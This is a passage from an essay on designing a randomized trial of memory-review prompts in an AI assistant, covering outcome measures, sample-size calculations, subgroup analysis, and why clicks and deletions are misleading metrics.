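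The main outcome should be whether the assistant's memory ends up as users want it. In the study's last month, everyone in all three groups would see ten random items from their own assistant's memory and say whether each is right and whether they want it kept. The researchers would compare the share of wrong or unwanted items across the groups. Like the Mayo Clinic survey, this would include everyone, not just people who come forward. Answering the questions amounts to a memory review, so asking them earlier would make the usual-product group an unfair comparison. The researchers would need to ask separately about useful items that people had deleted.

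Satisfaction would be a weaker main outcome. Nine of the 40 people in MemUse gave almost the same rating after every session, so their ratings could hardly show an improvement.

The trial should also look for harm. A review might distress a bereaved person, or make people stop telling the assistant about symptoms they need help with. An independent committee could check for these harms during the trial and end a group's participation if necessary.

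Researchers should include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis, even people who never opened the message. People who open a review are probably more careful about privacy to begin with, so comparing them with those who don't would make the review look more effective than it is.

Tests of check-ins about reliance need to measure different outcomes, such as how much time people spend with others and whether they want to use the assistant more while liking it less. A company could run these tests on the same users by randomly assigning them a second time, independently of the first. That would also show whether people who get both kinds of message find the combination too much.

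### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 2% of users correct at least one memory in a year without a review, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

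where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. With 0.02 and 0.04, this is about 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or roughly 1,140 people per group.

That is a small trial for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the number of people needed depends heavily on the rates. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,820 people per group. If corrections were as rare as changes of consent were in CHRIS, where one participant in 600 changed a choice, detecting a doubling would take about 14,000 per group. A university team would struggle to recruit that many, so it would probably need the company's help.

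The trial above also compares the review with two other groups, so a false positive could arise in either comparison. Halving the significance level for each comparison corrects for this and raises the required sample from 1,140 to about 1,380 participants per group. If a fifth of them are likely to drop out, the company would need to start with about 1,730 per group.

The average result can also look good when the review works badly for some users. Older people might find the review harder to use, as older participants in CHRIS did with its consent platform, or they might benefit more because they had never found the settings page. If 15% of users are over 65, a group of 1,140 includes only about 170 of them. To detect the same rise among older users alone, the company would need 7,600 people per group, or it could recruit 1,140 older users for each. It would need even more people to show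 that a review helps older users more than younger ones.

Other groups worth examining include disabled people who rely on the assistant's memory to avoid repeating themselves, people with many sensitive items stored, and people reading in a second language. The researchers should choose the groups before they see the results. If the review has no effect in any of ten groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

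### What clicks and deletions leave out

A company would learn little about whether check-ins work by just counting how many people press the button. Some people click because they want to read the review, and others because they want to dismiss it. As with cookie banners, a designer can also raise the click rate by making the button larger or the wording more alarming, and a team judged on clicks has an incentive to do both.

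A low click rate is just as hard to interpret, as CTRL's emails about new research showed.

Deletions are a more meaningful measure because they change what the assistant keeps, but people sometimes reverse them. Suppose a company tries two reviews on 1,000 people each. The first opens with "312 memories" in red, and 120 people delete something, but 60 of them restore it within a month. The second calmly lists the five most doubtful items, and 80 people delete something, but only four of them restore it. The second review led to more deletions that people stood by, 76 compared with 60, and far fewer that they regretted, even though the first looks 50% better if the company counts only deletions.

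A review can also succeed without any deletions, as when Ruth reads hers, understands it and decides to keep everything. Her decision would look the same in the company's records as that of someone who pressed "Keep all" without reading. The company could tell them apart only by asking each of them what they had just agreed to keep.

The correction rate has a similar weakness, since it would fall if the company made its memory more accurate and users had fewer mistakes to fix. A better measure is the share of mistakes that a review catches. Suppose the final survey suggests that users who never got a review have an average of four wrong items each, and users who did have three. The review has then removed about one in four mistakes, and the company can compare that share across versions of the product even as the memory improves.
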